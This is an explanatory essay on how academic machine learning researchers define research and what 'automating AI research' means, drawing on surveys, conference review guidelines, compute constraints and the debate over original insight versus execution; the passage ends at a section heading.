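# What academic machine learning researchers count as research when judging automation

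## Academic machine learning research and what "automating" it can mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve at a task by adjusting to data, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Language models, image classifiers and recommendation systems are all examples of such programs. Universities and companies both do machine learning research, and they often study the same subjects and present work at the same conferences. Academic machine learning research is the work that university groups do and publish openly, mostly as short conference papers.

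AI systems now do a growing share of the labour in academic machine learning research. "Automating AI research" is a common phrase in forecasts and company announcements, but people use it to mean different things. Many academics think of research as finding a good question, having a new idea, proving it or testing it in modest experiments, and writing a paper. For them, automating research means automating the original insight, so a program that does most of the coding has not automated research. Other academics, and many researchers at companies, consider other parts of the work more important. The two groups disagree partly about what current systems can do and partly about what research consists of.

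### Who does the research, and how a project runs

A university group usually has a professor, perhaps one or two postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who work on short contracts), and a handful of PhD students. The professor wins the grants and picks the broad directions, and the students spend three to six years learning research by doing it. A student normally does the hands-on work of a project and is listed first on the paper, and the professor is often listed last. A machine learning thesis may consist of three or four such papers with an introduction. Its examiners, like the papers' reviewers, look for an original contribution, meaning something nobody knew or had available before.

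In an opinion piece for Times Higher Education, university leaders Bashir Al-Hashimi of King's College London and Nick Jennings of Loughborough University write that the student brings "curiosity, creativity and effort", the supervisor brings "wisdom, values and judgement", and language models are now a third partner. Their description leaves out how much of the effort goes into dealing with broken code. They divide research in any discipline into six stages: selecting a problem, assessing what people already know, generating ideas and hypotheses, conducting the research, analysing the results and communicating them. Machine learning projects loosely follow that order.

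In a made-up example, a PhD student spends 20 weeks on a project that leads to one paper. The student starts with a vague interest in why small language models lose old skills when they are trained on new ones. The first three weeks go into reading, talking with the professor and problem formulation, which means turning that interest into a question precise enough for a proof or an experiment to answer. Other groups already mix some of the old training examples back in, and this helps, so the student asks which examples to keep when there is room for only a few. One idea is to keep those on which the model's output shifts most in the first minutes of the new training. Someone also has to decide whether the question and the idea are worth 20 weeks. That takes research judgement, the ability to tell in advance which questions and ideas are worth pursuing, which researchers often call taste.

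The student spends the next eight weeks implementing and debugging. This involves getting another group's model running, writing the selection rule and rebuilding three rival methods so that the comparison is fair. Two of those weeks go into finding out why one rival performs worse than in its original paper. The student then spends five weeks running and analysing experiments small enough for the few graphics processors (the chips used to train such models) that a university group has. The student trains small models, repeats each run from several random starting points, and switches off parts of the method one at a time to see which ones account for its performance. The last four weeks are spent writing the paper to meet a deadline.

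| Stage | Weeks (invented) | Share of the time | Part of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and idea | 3 | 15% | Ideation |
| Implementing and debugging | 8 | 40% | Execution |
| Running and analysing experiments | 5 | 25% | Execution |
| Writing | 4 | 20% | Execution |

Ideation is the part of research that produces questions, hypotheses and new methods. Execution is carrying out an idea by coding, debugging, running experiments, analyzing the results and writing them up. In the invented project, ideation takes three weeks and execution takes 17.

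The split is cruder than it looks in the table. If a run in week 14 gives an unexpected result and the student thinks of a new hypothesis to explain it, ideation has happened in the middle of execution, and a timesheet would not record it. Some machine learning papers prove theorems and contain hardly any experiments. For those, the eight weeks of coding are instead eight weeks of failed proofs, during which it is hard to separate having the idea from carrying it out. The shares also measure only time, and researchers disagree about whether three weeks can account for most of what makes the paper worth reading.

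Peer review follows the 20 weeks: other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal publishes it. At the large machine learning conferences, authors submit without their names, and the organisers send each paper to several reviewers, often three or four. The reviewers are unpaid and mostly write papers in the same field. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives a score, the authors get a short period to reply, and a more senior researcher weighs the exchange and recommends acceptance or rejection. The process takes some months. The top venues, the field's selective peer-reviewed conferences and journals, reject most submissions, and authors usually revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next venue. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best-known machine learning conferences, and JMLR is a journal.

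### Dividing the work more finely

Researchers who want to measure automation need smaller units than four stages. The research institute Epoch AI first considered O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks, but found it too coarse. The first task listed under the nearest job title is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anybody in the industry. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of over 60 tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

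Deciding and designing fall mostly under ideation, and the other four under execution. The fit is imperfect because Epoch AI drew its list from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. For example, "Run" includes keeping large hardware clusters and customer products working, which PhD students don't do.

Epoch AI also grades automation from 0 to 5, which is more useful for a university project than a plain yes or no. At grade 2, AI speeds up parts of a task, while a human mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At grade 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the human supervises and approves. At grade 5, it works end to end with little or no human involvement. For example, one student might have a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write, run and correct code) draft pieces of the implementation and then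 check every line, while another hands over all eight weeks of implementation and inspects the result. Both would say that they had automated their coding, but the first would be at about grade 2 and the second at about grade 4. Epoch AI's grades for current systems are staff estimates that it calls quite subjective.

### Four published meanings

Two of the most widely used definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016 among authors at top venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, JMLR or two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The sample mixes university and company researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580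 researchers* presents the following round. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that staff of frontier labs are probably under-represented in that round, because their employers publish less and less at these venues.

One ESPAI question is about **the occupation "AI researcher"**, listed alongside truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson. Grace and colleagues count an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines" could do it better than people do and for less money. This definition covers the whole job, which in the invented project means all 20 weeks, including the decision to start. Because the machines must be unaided, a student and a machine working together would not count.

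Grace and colleagues do not define what the job includes. A professor may think of supervising students and refereeing papers, while a company researcher may think of improving the next model. They also told respondents to ignore aspects of a job where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. Al-Hashimi and Jennings argue that a language model cannot be an author because nobody can hold it accountable. A respondent who agrees could treat accountability as one of the aspects to ignore or as a part of the job that no machine can take over, and would give very different dates depending on which they chose. About one in ten of those who saw one version of this question skipped it, more than for any other opinion question in the survey.

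A separate ESPAI question concerns a machine learning paper. In the full wording, given in Appendix C of the article by Grace and colleagues, the system starts from "a one sentence description of a research question in machine learning". It must then conduct a study that bears on the answer and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, "without more input from humans". This task is narrower than the short version in the body of the article, to "research and write" a high-quality paper, which sounds like the whole of academic research.

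A human supplies the question, and the system has to deliver a paper. In the invented project, someone would type in the question of which old examples to keep, and the system would do the remaining 17 weeks of work. It would also have to think of a selection rule or, perhaps, just carefully compare rules that other groups had already proposed. Such a comparison would also help answer the question, and if reviewers might accept a paper on it, the system passes without a new method of its own.

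Two neighbouring tasks in the same appendix show how much a task depends on what the system is given at the start. A system replicating a published study is given the question and the method, so the task is almost entirely execution. A system doing mathematics has to prove publishable theorems, "including generating the theorems to prove", so it must also find something worth proving. Grace and colleagues set no such requirement for the system that writes machine learning papers. For all these tasks, "feasible" means that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", so a task can count as feasible before anyone has built a system that does it.

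For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, nine of them academics (three professors, a postdoc and five PhD students). When the term "AI systems for AI R&D automation" first came up in an interview, they defined it as systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They adapted the term from Eth, whose stricter definition required that such systems could "substitute for any remote R&D workers" at the leading companies, and loosened it to avoid steering what participants imagined.

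This definition is about improving models, so it doesn't match academic research. An agent could carry out the student's entire project, including the idea, and still not meet the definition if nothing in the paper helped anyone build a frontier model. But a coding agent that saves engineers at one of those companies a few days a month arguably does meet it, depending on how one reads "meaningfully". Eth's version requires far more, close to automating the occupation in ESPAI, but it still concerns company staff.

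In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which is something smaller than any of these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that people direct and that handles clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to occupy an experienced researcher for several days. The 17 weeks of execution in the invented project contain perhaps 20 to 30 tasks of that size, and the student would still have to divide up the work, assign the tasks and combine the results. The claim that the intern exists rests on OpenAI's own measurements, which also show that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

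OpenAI describes much of AI research as labour-intensive work to get an improvement into one of its core models. The steps it lists are designing the change, writing evaluations, building infrastructure to test the change at scale and catching bugs during training, and they do not include writing a paper. People still "judge which ideas and results to pursue", and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write. OpenAI hopes to have what it calls an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that system too is meant to work under human supervision.

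OpenAI's most quoted figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, measures effort. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly interprets it as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. At that rate, agents would contribute 310 agent-workdays alongside the student's 100 working days, but the question about old examples would still come from the student.

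None of the four definitions singles out having an idea. ESPAI's occupation implicitly includes it, ESPAI's paper task may or may not require it, and the other two definitions can be met without it. A researcher who equates research with having ideas will therefore find the closest match in a survey item about mathematics.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI) also asked respondents to judge an argument that begins "If AI systems do nearly all research and development". Honest readers could disagree about when that condition is met. If agents took over all of the execution in the student's project, they would do 17 of its 20 weeks of work. Somebody who counts hours could fairly call that nearly all of it, while somebody who counts original contributions might say that the agents had made none.

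## What conferences, careers and limited computing power reward as research

Academics who put the original idea at the centre of research have practical reasons. Reviewers ask what is new in a paper, examiners ask the same about a thesis, and a group with a handful of graphics processors cannot compete with a company on the size of its experiments. These conditions lead these academics to see research as problem formulation, conceptual novelty, theory and small-compute experiments that such a group can run. Most papers combine two or three of these.

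### The four parts in actual papers

Problem formulation can account for much of a paper's value. A common complaint at universities is that academics cannot afford pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. That complaint is too vague to test. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) turned it into a question with a definite answer: how many days would it take to train a given model on given graphics processors? Much of their answer is a table of days, which another group with the same hardware could check.

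A paper can also fail because it doesn't show that its problem exists. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide includes two sample reviews, one leaning towards acceptance and one towards rejection. The second is of a paper that proposed a fix for a fault in temporal-difference learning, a way of teaching programs to predict future rewards. The reviewer's main argument begins with the complaint that the paper never showed "the problem it is trying to solve is a real thing", separate from the ordinary difficulty of generalising to new situations.

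Conceptual novelty means a new way of looking at a problem or attacking it. The more favourable ICLR sample review concerns Dual-AC, a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Many such programs have two components: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the actions will bring. Dual-AC treats the two as opponents in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so that the same mathematics covers both. The reviewer considers the main contribution to be extending that mathematics from one step ahead to several. This novelty is modest, but the reviewer still thought it could be a significant contribution. The reviewer then asks several questions about priority, including whether an earlier paper had already proved one theorem and whether another theorem was "completely new".

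Theory papers prove statements about learning in general. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) quotes sentences about two connected results. Schmidt and colleagues showed that, in a simple mathematical model, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) needs substantially more training examples to withstand deliberately misleading inputs than to be accurate on ordinary ones. Yair Carmon and colleagues then proved in 2019 that examples without labels, which are cheap to collect, can close that gap. The second result depends on the first, because nobody could ask how to close the gap until it had been proved to exist.

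Small-compute experiments depend on careful design. Khandelwal and colleagues wanted training times for many combinations of model and hardware, some of which would have taken years to run. They timed a few training steps in each configuration and multiplied to estimate the full run. This covered nearly 3,000 configurations in about 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), or roughly ten days on eight processors. The rejected paper from the ICLR guide also used small experiments, on two classic toy control problems and the video game Pong. The reviewer objected that there were too few runs, that most differences were not statistically significant, and that the paper left out details a reader would need to interpret the results, but did not object to the experiments' size.

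### What conferences ask reviewers to look for

In their 2026 instructions, the big conferences count more than new ideas as original. NeurIPS reviewers assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. To judge originality, they consider whether a paper offers new insights, tasks, problem framings, metrics or methods, or a well-reasoned combination of existing techniques. The organisers add that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. To judge significance, reviewers ask whether others are likely to use the ideas or build on them, and whether the work handles a difficult task better than before.

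Authors submitting to NeurIPS also choose one of five contribution types, which changes how reviewers apply the criteria. Most papers are "General". Reviewers should not mark down a "Theory" paper for lacking experiments, and a new definition or mathematical framework can count as a significant result. Formulating a problem therefore earns credit even when the paper does not solve an old one. "Use-Inspired" papers may apply existing methods to a real need outside the field if the authors analyse why their choices work or fail.

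The "Concept & Feasibility" type comes closest to the view that research is original insight. It is for ideas too large for one paper to validate, and the organisers set a high bar for their originality. They also set a high bar for "Negative Results", which must contradict something people in the field believe. Their example of a result that falls short is a proof that a linear classifier, which can only draw straight boundaries, cannot separate categories with a curved boundary between them. The proof would be correct and the fact matters, but readers already know it or would not be surprised by it.

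ICML reviewers score soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. Originality may come from a creative combination of existing ideas, an application to a real-world use case, or a proof that removes a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem. The organisers describe the accepting grades mostly in terms of technical solidity and impact. A "weak accept", for example, is for a solid paper that advances at least one sub-area with a contribution others are likely to build on. They explicitly list lack of novelty as a reason only for the lowest grade, where the first example is a paper with "well-known results". Read literally, the scale makes originality a minimum requirement, and a paper's grade above that minimum depends on its significance, but reviewers often disagree with one another and may not apply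 it that way.

ICLR asks reviewers to judge whether a paper will bring enough value to the community and "contribute new knowledge". The organisers tell reviewers twice that a paper need not achieve state-of-the-art results, meaning the best score so far on a standard test. In 2026 AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, separated the criteria further by requiring reviewers to rate soundness, significance and novelty individually and justify each rating.

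All three large conferences remind reviewers that an accepted paper need not contain a new method or a record score. Organisers probably would not keep repeating this if reviewers always followed it. In *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) call novelty assessment a central but understudied part of peer review, and their title echoes a common complaint in rejections. In its track for evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS tells reviewers who argue a lack of novelty to point to the earlier work, because vague statements are unfairly hard for authors to answer. An author who has received a few vague complaints about novelty will learn to put a new method at the front of the paper, even though the conferences don't require one.

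### Venues that ask for something else

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal, does not require novelty for acceptance. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings if they are clearly presented. Reviewers who are unsure whether readers would be interested should assume that some would. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". A class report that only repeats a published experiment would probably be rejected, but a systematic study of how well a published method works in other settings could be accepted.

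Novelty still matters at TMLR in other ways. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, editors should reject papers that wrongly claim to be the first to do something or merely re-implement an idea others have already reproduced. Editors also give a "Featured" certification to some accepted papers that are significant, novel and well supported, comparing them to papers a leading conference would choose for a talk. A conference judges correctness, novelty and importance in one decision, whereas TMLR judges correctness at acceptance and recognises novelty and importance afterwards with a label. Its editors also think a fully AI-generated paper is unlikely to be accepted at present, but TMLR puts this warning under interest and clear communication, so the objection does not depend on novelty.

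The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, which continues its older datasets-and-benchmarks track, comes closer than the main conference to rewarding execution for its own sake. A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare systems, and its creators can show originality by designing new tasks or revealing flaws in existing tests, without having to beat anybody's score. For software tools, reviewers check that a tool is robust, well engineered and documented clearly enough for others to install and extend, and they normally reject a submission that comes without code. In the invented 20-week project, the product of the eight weeks of implementation might be the submission itself. A large new dataset is not enough on its own, because its creators also have to explain which claims about AI systems it allows researchers to test.

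Position papers at ICML do not have to include experiments. In this track, authors argue for a view about the field, such as a research priority or a change in how researchers evaluate their work. Reviewers score the support for the position, its significance, its potential to start a discussion, the clarity of the argument and the treatment of related work. They do not score originality, and they should not comment on whether they agree. Papers that present a new algorithm without arguing for a position belong in the main track. Few people would have position papers in mind when they talk about automating machine learning research.

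### What influential papers claim for themselves

Birhane and colleagues studied what authors emphasise when they present their work. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. In each paper they read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, tried it on ten papers, and added new values as they found them, ending with 59.

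Birhane and colleagues read parts of 100 papers and found performance, usually a better score than earlier methods on some dataset, presented as a selling point in 96% of them. Generalisation followed at 89%, building on past work at 88%, quantitative evidence at 85% and efficiency at 84%. Novelty came sixth, at 77%, even though they counted implicit signs such as "we propose" as well as explicit claims to a new approach.

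These percentages do not measure how much novelty matters to acceptance. A paper counts once for a value whether the value appears in one sentence or twenty, and authors may leave novelty unstated when the new method is obvious from the title. Highly cited papers also differ from ordinary ones, since people often cite a paper because they use its method. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately about which values a given paper contained, although they agreed better on the ranking of the values. Still, in the field's most influential papers, authors justified their work by its scores at least as often as by its novelty, which is some evidence against the view that the field values ideas above all.

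The kind of novelty matters too. Birhane and colleagues found that authors mostly emphasised a new method or theoretical result. Very few justified their work by applying an existing method to a new domain or by making a new philosophical argument. The "Use-Inspired" type at NeurIPS and the position-paper track at ICML now allow for such work.

The study's newest papers date from 2019, before language models took over much of the field. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, drawn from 86 venues. They used automatic classifiers based on word lists to detect ten values. In computer vision, a large branch of machine learning, abstracts stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as in the earlier study. Across the AI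 subfields, authors expressed seven of the ten values more often as the decade went on. This may mean only that authors became better at advertising their work, so it is weak evidence of what they valued. The classifiers also rely on wording, so they count a phrase such as "propose a technique" as a sign of novelty even if the technique is a small variation on an old one.

### The thesis and the author list

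Universities generally award a doctorate only for an original contribution to knowledge, though the wording differs between them. Examiners read the thesis and, in many countries, question the candidate in person about what is new in it and how much of that is the candidate's own work. Candidates whose theses consist of co-authored papers often have to state who did what in each one. The student in the invented project would name as the contribution the rule for choosing old training examples and the evidence that it works. The two weeks spent finding out why a rival method performed badly would hardly appear, unless the student had found that the original paper was wrong.

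A supervisor who has prepared ten students for that examination has explained many times how a contribution differs from hard work. Examiners often accept a careful comparison or a useful dataset, so a contribution need not be a brilliant idea. But labour alone, however skilled, does not earn the degree.

Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, everyone who made a "significant contribution" to the research is an author, and other contributors go in the acknowledgements. Hiring committees and scholarship panels look especially closely at a candidate's first-author papers, and the first author is normally whoever did the hands-on work. Author order often stays open until late. ICLR 2027 lets authors change it after the abstract deadline but not add anyone. Groups that cannot or do not want to rank themselves use a note saying that all contributed equally, as Birhane and her five colleagues did.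 Many theory papers list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who had the idea.

If a professor suggests the question about old training examples and a student spends 17 weeks answering it, the student's name still comes first. In this case, author order gives more credit for execution than it would if only original insight counted. This may be partly because the ideas the student has along the way are hard to separate from the labour.

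Conferences give less attention to coding in their rules on AI assistance. In 2026, ICLR asked authors to disclose any significant use of language models in "research ideation/writing". In its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS wants authors to document important or unusual uses in their methodology, but they need not mention "basic coding assistance", which it groups with spell checking. It also does not allow agents or language models as authors. A student who writes the code for a project can expect to be its first author, while an agent that writes a good part of the same code may not be mentioned in the paper, depending on how the authors interpret "basic". Conference organisers may have been worried mainly about plagiarism and invented references, so these rules are weak evidence of what they think research is.

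### A few graphics processors for a few days

University groups work with far less computing power than companies. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic AI researchers about the hardware they could use for a single project. They got 50 responses from 35 institutions, about 60% of them from PhD students. The typical respondent could use four graphics processors for days at a time, and the usual range was one to eight. Some could keep them for weeks. Only 10% had access to the H100, then the newest chip for data centres, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for a processor, and another said the wait was much longer before deadlines.

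Computing power differed greatly between universities. A Swiss respondent mentioned a planned pool of H100s for all Swiss universities, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that it would have 10,000 of them. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer graphics cards. The exact percentages could easily be off, because the sample was small and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and the figures are now two and a half years old. An ordinary project probably still uses a handful of processors for some days.

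Their training times show how much this limits a group. Suppose the student in the invented project had to train models from scratch to compare the new method with three rivals, running all four methods from three random starting points each, for a total of 12 runs. The table gives the time on four A100s, a common data-centre processor, with the fastest settings Khandelwal and colleagues found. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

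| Model size | Days for one run | Days for 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 3 | 36 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 216 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 852 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 2,040 |

The student has five weeks for experiments. Even with the smallest model, the comparison would take slightly longer than that, without any tests of which part of the method matters. With the largest model in the table, it would take more than five and a half years, longer than many doctorates. Careful engineering cuts a single run of the one-billion-parameter model from 41 days with default settings to 18, but the larger models would still take too long.

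A company with thousands of processors can do all 12 runs at once, so a university group is at its greatest disadvantage on questions whose answers depend on scale. It does better with a theorem, a question that a small experiment can settle, or a problem that nobody at a company has thought to study. In each case, its advantage has to come from the choice of question or the idea. Researchers who have spent a career under these conditions may well conclude that research consists of ideas, and that automating research would mean automating them.

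However, much of this specialisation is forced by limited hardware. Most respondents to the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. Only 17% were pre-training models of under one billion parameters, while 70 to 80% used their processors for lighter work such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones. Birhane and colleagues found efficiency among the values expressed in 84% of the most cited papers they sampled, but only 15% of those papers expressed a preference for needing few resources. Efficiency more often meant being able to scale up. By 2018 and 2019, 79% of the papers had ties to companies through their authors or funding, almost as many as had ties to universities.

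A group with little computing power also often can't test whether a method that works in a small model still works in a large one. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what the field loses as a result. CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images with text, performed very well, and researchers credited much of the gain to its training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. More controlled experiments by Tschannen and colleagues in 2023 showed that the objective had received too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academic labs are the ideal place for such analyses, but a team at Google carried out this one.

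## The argument that automating research means automating original insight

Early in 2026, the journal Nature asked more than four dozen researchers who use AI in their work which jobs in science it threatens most. *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk* reports that many of them already see less demand for people who write research code or do basic data analysis, work that often falls to graduate students and postdocs. The Cypriot newspaper Politis gives more of the interviews in *Τα επιστημονικά επαγγέλματα που απειλεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, σύμφωνα με το Nature*. Hannah Wayment-Steele, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says there that she would have found a research programmer extremely useful in her lab five years ago but now sees no need for one. Jonathan Oppenheim, a quantum physicist at University College London, asks AI to review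 his papers before he submits them. He finds the comments useful but says that AI cannot come up with truly innovative ideas.

Many academics share Oppenheim's view that AI takes over more and more of the work but not the essential part of research. Not everyone Nature interviewed agreed. Liu (2026), a reporter for China's Science and Technology Daily, writes that the economist Anton Korinek considers even senior research jobs vulnerable if they are purely cognitive. Few of the people in these news reports work in machine learning, but several machine learning professors reason much as Oppenheim does.

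### The argument in four steps

Academics seldom write the reasoning out in full. Its holders would probably accept this version:

1. A piece of work counts as research because of its original contribution, whatever else went into it.
2. A researcher can hand the rest of the work to a student, an engineer or a software library, and it remains that researcher's research.
3. A machine that does the rest of the work is therefore a tool, like a compiler or a microscope.
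4. So nobody has automated research until a machine makes the original contribution.

The Substack essay *Does AI speed up research?* makes almost the whole argument. Its writers agree with the mathematician Richard Hamming, who gave a famous talk on how to do important research, that original ideas are hard to automate, and they see this as a reason to doubt that AI can automate research. Briefly's *Why AI can't automate science, according to a philosopher* argues that AI can assist with tasks that are part of science but is "still far away from automating science".

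The fourth step depends on an unlisted assumption, that automating an activity means automating whatever makes it count as that activity. Everyday usage is looser. People say that a factory has automated production even though managers still decide what to make. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, might well talk about research in the same way, since his *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes a huge amount of science as picking a direction, running experiments and checking the results. The academics' usage is also defensible, but it is a choice of words, and much of the disagreement over whether coding agents "automate research" comes from that choice.

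### What makes a piece of work research

There is a good case for the first step. Suppose that, in the last week of the invented student project, another group publishes the same rule for choosing old training examples, with the same experiments. After 20 weeks of hard work, the student has little left to publish. Or suppose somebody settles a well-known open problem with a half-page proof that took an afternoon to write down. Any theory venue would want it. So an original contribution is necessary for research, and it is enough even when it takes hardly any labour.

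People who make this argument often replace "original contribution" with "original insight", which is narrower. For the table of training times by Khandelwal and colleagues, asking the question took some thought, but without the timing runs there would have been nothing to publish. In a paper like that, execution produces the contribution. Academics who accept such papers as research, as the big conferences do, can't dismiss a machine that does the execution as only doing the labour. They can still answer that someone had to see that the table was worth making, but then their argument rests more on research judgement than on originality.

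Some academics would replace the first step with the claim that research exists to produce human understanding. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues this in his ICML 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He objects to the idea that the point of science is to get from problem to solution, and calls human understanding "central to the very purposes behind why we do science". The Bullshit Machines, an online course by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington, describes papers as "merely a vehicle" for what research teaches people.

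If they are right, a machine could find and prove a new theorem without automating science, because nobody would yet understand why the theorem is true. This position is much safer than Oppenheim's, since no improvement in AI could refute it, but it is also less informative. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a machine will find the next important method before a person does, because the machine's discovery wouldn't count until a person understood it. Narayanan himself expects new jobs for people who work backwards from AI solutions to an explanation, and those jobs would exist only if machines were producing solutions worth explaining.

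### Handing the work to a student

The argument draws on researchers' everyday experience of delegating work. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. To explore a new idea, Papailiopoulos used to put together a clumsy test himself or "ask a student to run something short for signal", and he went deeper if the result looked promising. He now does that first test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a few days of GPU time. The idea was still his when a student ran the test, and there seems to be no more reason to credit it to a program that runs the same test than to the student.

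Colin Raffel, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, delegates more. *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (Raffel, 2026) describes how he gave one of Google's smaller models a basic description of some experiments and pointers to the documentation. The model wrote and debugged the scripts and launched the jobs in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. He or a student would have needed a day or two. Raffel admits that part of his self-worth depends on being good at this kind of work. He also remembers a successful junior researcher who thought all his colleagues were smarter than he was and decided to succeed by running experiments faster than they did, so for that researcher, at least, execution was part of the contribution.

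The argument treats a student, an engineer and a software library as interchangeable, but authorship customs in the field distinguish between them. Nobody lists a library as an author, an engineer may get only an acknowledgement, and the student who does the hands-on work is normally first author. So delegating enough of the work does change whose research it is.

Whether a PhD student who executes a supervisor's idea is doing research depends on how much the supervisor has already decided. If the supervisor in the invented project supplied the question, the selection rule and a list of experiments, and everything worked as planned, the student did something close to an engineer's job, and a thesis examiner might well ask what the candidate contributed. If the supervisor supplied only the question, the student had to invent the rule, and few academics would hesitate to call that research.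 Most projects probably fall between these cases. For example, the supervisor proposes a rule, it fails in week 14, and the student works out why and finds one that succeeds. The supervisor contributed a real idea, but it didn't determine what the paper would say.

Some AI developers have built systems to imitate such a student. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) follows the workflow of a "novice student researcher". It starts from one published paper and its code, identifies limitations, hypothesizes an improvement, runs experiments until the results improve, and writes a paper. Academics who count this work as research when a first-year student does it have to explain why it isn't research when the system does it. It is consistent to say that neither is doing research, but that means accepting that much of the work in the first year or two of a doctorate, including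 some that gets published, isn't research.

Academics can respond in two ways. The first is to say that the student's work matters because doing it makes the student a scientist. Information Matters' *In Defense of Human Led Science* (2026) calls the years of developing expertise "constitutive of what it means to be a scientist". That is a good reason to keep training students, but it leaves open whether the system's paper contributes anything.

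The other reason is responsibility, which Al-Hashimi and Jennings cited in Times Higher Education for refusing language models authorship. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, also relies on it in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025). Tan expects AI to take over routine production and wants scientists to answer for what they choose and publish, because "You can't hide behind 'the AI said so.'" A student can defend a result in front of examiners and suffer if it turns out to be fraudulent. But a professor who signs a paper also answers for the student's code, so responsibility alone can't separate the person who did the research from the person who vouches for it.

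### How derivatives became a function call

Machine learning researchers have automated parts of their own research before. The third step of the argument predicts that when this happens, the automated work becomes a tool and people keep calling the remaining work research. Automatic differentiation fits this prediction very closely.

A program trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the network's parameters to reduce its error. To do this, it uses derivatives, which measure how much the error changes when each parameter changes slightly. Researchers who introduced a new model used to work out these derivatives by hand and then code them. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) describes the effort as considerable, and software that computes derivatives automatically as "underused, if not unknown" in the field.

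The alternative works because even a long program consists of elementary operations with simple derivatives. Software records the operations and combines their derivatives by the chain rule. For example, to differentiate the sine of x² at x = 1, it multiplies the derivative of the squaring step, 2x, which is 2, by the derivative of the sine step, cos(x²), which is about 0.54. The result, about 1.08, is the derivative of the whole expression at that point, and nobody had to derive a formula for it. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is a specialised version of this procedure. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) recounts how researchers independently reinvented it several times.

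By 2018 automatic differentiation was a black box inside PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, according to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018). A student now writes the model and calls a function to get the derivatives. This removed work that once filled many researchers' days, but no one argues that PyTorch has automated part of machine learning research, and a page of hand-derived formulas would add nothing to most papers. Inventing the technique was research, and so was making it fast, since a naive implementation can produce inefficient code, but using it is not research.

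This example favors the academics' view, though, because deriving the formulas was always execution. Two competent people would arrive at the same derivative for the same model. Work that the field used to prize as original is a harder test of that view.

### When programs began designing networks

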